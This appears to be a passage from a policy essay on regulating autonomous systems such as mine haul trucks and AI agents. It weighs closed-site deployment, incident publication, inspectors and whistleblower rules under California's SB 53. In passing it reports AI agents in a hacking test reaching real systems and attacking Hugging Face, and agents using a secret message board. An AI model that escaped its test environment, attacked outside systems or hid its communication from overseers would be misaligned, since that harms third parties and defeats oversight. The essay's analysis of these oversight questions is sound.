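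California officials may share SB 53 reports with the federal government and other state agencies, but they don't have to, and they must strongly consider trade secrets and security first. SB 53 doesn't require them to warn other developers. A sharing rule also can't help with a failure that the operator hasn't noticed. OpenAI might have learned from Anthropic's January 2026 case that agents in a hacking test could reach real systems, but Anthropic found the case only after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

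### A private record as an argument for public use

A company with millions of safe hours on a closed site may cite them when it wants to operate in public. Even an accurate record can greatly understate the danger, because it depends on how often people were nearby as well as on how well the machine works.

Suppose a robot makes a dangerous movement once in every 10,000 hours. In a warehouse where someone is within reach 1% of the time, it will hit a person about once in a million hours. In a shop where someone is within reach half the time, the same robot will hit a person about once in 20,000 hours, or 50 times as often. This assumes that shoppers provoke dangerous movements no more often than trained staff do, so it probably understates the risk in the shop.

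An AI agent's internal record has the same weakness if the agent worked with engineers who know its faults. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not cover ordinary accidents, and companies have a defence if their statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before release and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but this helps only with the worst dangers.

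This gap is foreseeable, but so far there is little documented evidence of it. A public regulator can largely close it by counting hours on closed sites separately and asking for evidence from conditions similar to those in which the system will operate.

### Is it better to start on closed sites?

There is a good case for letting autonomous systems start on closed sites. Early mistakes by a 300-ton truck with new software should be less dangerous in a mine than on a motorway. Workers at the mine, unlike pedestrians, are trained and have agreed to work near the machines, and the owner can give each of them a stop button. An accident can harm only a limited number of people, and engineers have time to fix faults before the public is exposed.

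But this argument depends on sites sharing what they learn. Suppose a design flaw causes five accidents before engineers understand it, and each accident does one unit of harm on a closed site and ten in public. If the technology starts on one closed site and everyone learns from it, the total harm is 5 units. If it starts in public, where everyone can see what went wrong, the total is 50. But if four closed sites each learn the lesson separately and keep it to themselves, their accidents do 20 units of harm. The public release then does another 50, for a total of 70, which is worse than starting in public.

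If the lesson becomes known outside the site for a share p of flaws, the average harm from starting on closed sites is 5p + 70(1 − p), which is below 50 when p exceeds about 31%. The numbers are invented, and the threshold would be lower if the difference between private and public harm were larger. Still, closed sites can be the better place to start even if many lessons stay private, but not if nearly all of them do.

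The site's boundary also has to contain the harm. If an accident on a closed site did ten units of harm, as much as one in public, starting there would still cause 50 units of harm even with perfect sharing, so it would have no advantage.

Mines meet the second condition well, because the trucks stay in the pit, but they meet the first only in part. Regulators have published some useful accounts, and Western Australia's 2026 traffic code reflects several known accidents, but most driverless trucks work in China, where outsiders learn very little. Training has protected workers less than its supporters might expect, since trained workers still drive in front of trucks.

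The argument is much weaker for AI agents with an internet connection, which have already harmed organisations outside the companies that ran them. Those companies' staff were highly skilled and still missed or misread the early signs. Developers also have less time to learn, since they often release a model within weeks or months of first using it. Humanoid robots are closer to haul trucks in this respect, and it makes sense to use them in factories first, as long as somebody outside the factory finds out what goes wrong.

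### Which remedies are worth the cost?

Regulators have five main ways to get the lessons out, and most already exist in some industry.

| Remedy | Cost | What can stay confidential | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans filed before use | Moderate, and may delay a project | Most of the plan | Little direct evidence |
| Published incidents with hours of use | Low where operators already keep logs | Technical details and some names | Good evidence that publicity changes behaviour |
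| Independent investigation | High per case, but cases are few | Witness statements and raw evidence | Long use in aviation and rail, no controlled test |
| Inspectors on site | High and continuing | Most of what inspectors see | Good evidence from ordinary workplaces |
| Protected reporting by staff | Low | The identity of the person reporting | Many reports, but an uncertain effect on accidents |

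Having to file a plan before use makes a company think about failures while the design is still cheap to change. British Columbia's mining code also requires procedures for entering autonomous areas, restarting operations and switching machines between manual and autonomous modes, according to Canadian Mining Journal. Several of the accidents in Australia arose in these situations. But a good plan does not guarantee that people follow it. In December 2025, a worker in the province boarded a driverless truck without protection.

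For an AI company, a similar plan would list the systems an agent can reach, the events that count as losing control and the people who can shut the agent down. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks that cover some of this. But no regulator has to approve a framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer. The EU's maximum penalty of 3% would be 15 times as much.

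Publishing incidents and operating hours would close more of the gaps than any other remedy. It would also be cheap, because trucks and AI agents already produce detailed logs. There is fairly good evidence that naming companies improves compliance. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson found that one OSHA press release about an employer's serious safety violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as about 210 inspections would have.

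However, managers may report fewer near misses if journalists can identify them. A reasonable compromise is to name the operator when someone is seriously hurt or a system escapes its site, and to omit names from reports of lesser failures. Regulators should publish hours of use in both cases, combined across companies if necessary.

Independent investigators are useful when the operator's own account may be incomplete, as with Cruise's report on its San Francisco accident. An auditor chosen and paid by the company is a weaker substitute. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration launched its voluntary accord in September, the US vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December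 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the deadlines is for publishing the auditors' findings.

Inspections have the best evidence behind them. California's workplace safety agency chose some employers for inspection at random, so Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) could compare them with similar employers that it did not inspect. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and their cost fell by 26%. It is uncertain whether this would carry over to AI, because an inspector can see a missing guardrail but needs help to interpret a million transcripts.

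Full-time inspection would take far fewer people at AI companies than at mines. Placing two inspectors at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take 12 people, compared with about 600 for the almost 300 mines in GlobalData's records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Congress had not passed it or either of the other main frontier AI proposals by early December.

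Staff often know about a danger before an inspector arrives. California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices agents using a secret message board would have to rely on the state's more general whistleblower law.

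Aviation has a broader system, which has let American pilots and controllers report their mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names before it shares the reports, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system has collected more than a million reports. It is hard to measure how many accidents it has prevented, but it would not need to prevent many to justify its low cost. AI companies could set up a similar system with a body that has no power to punish them. It should also accept reports from contractors, since they may be the ones monitoring the agents at night.
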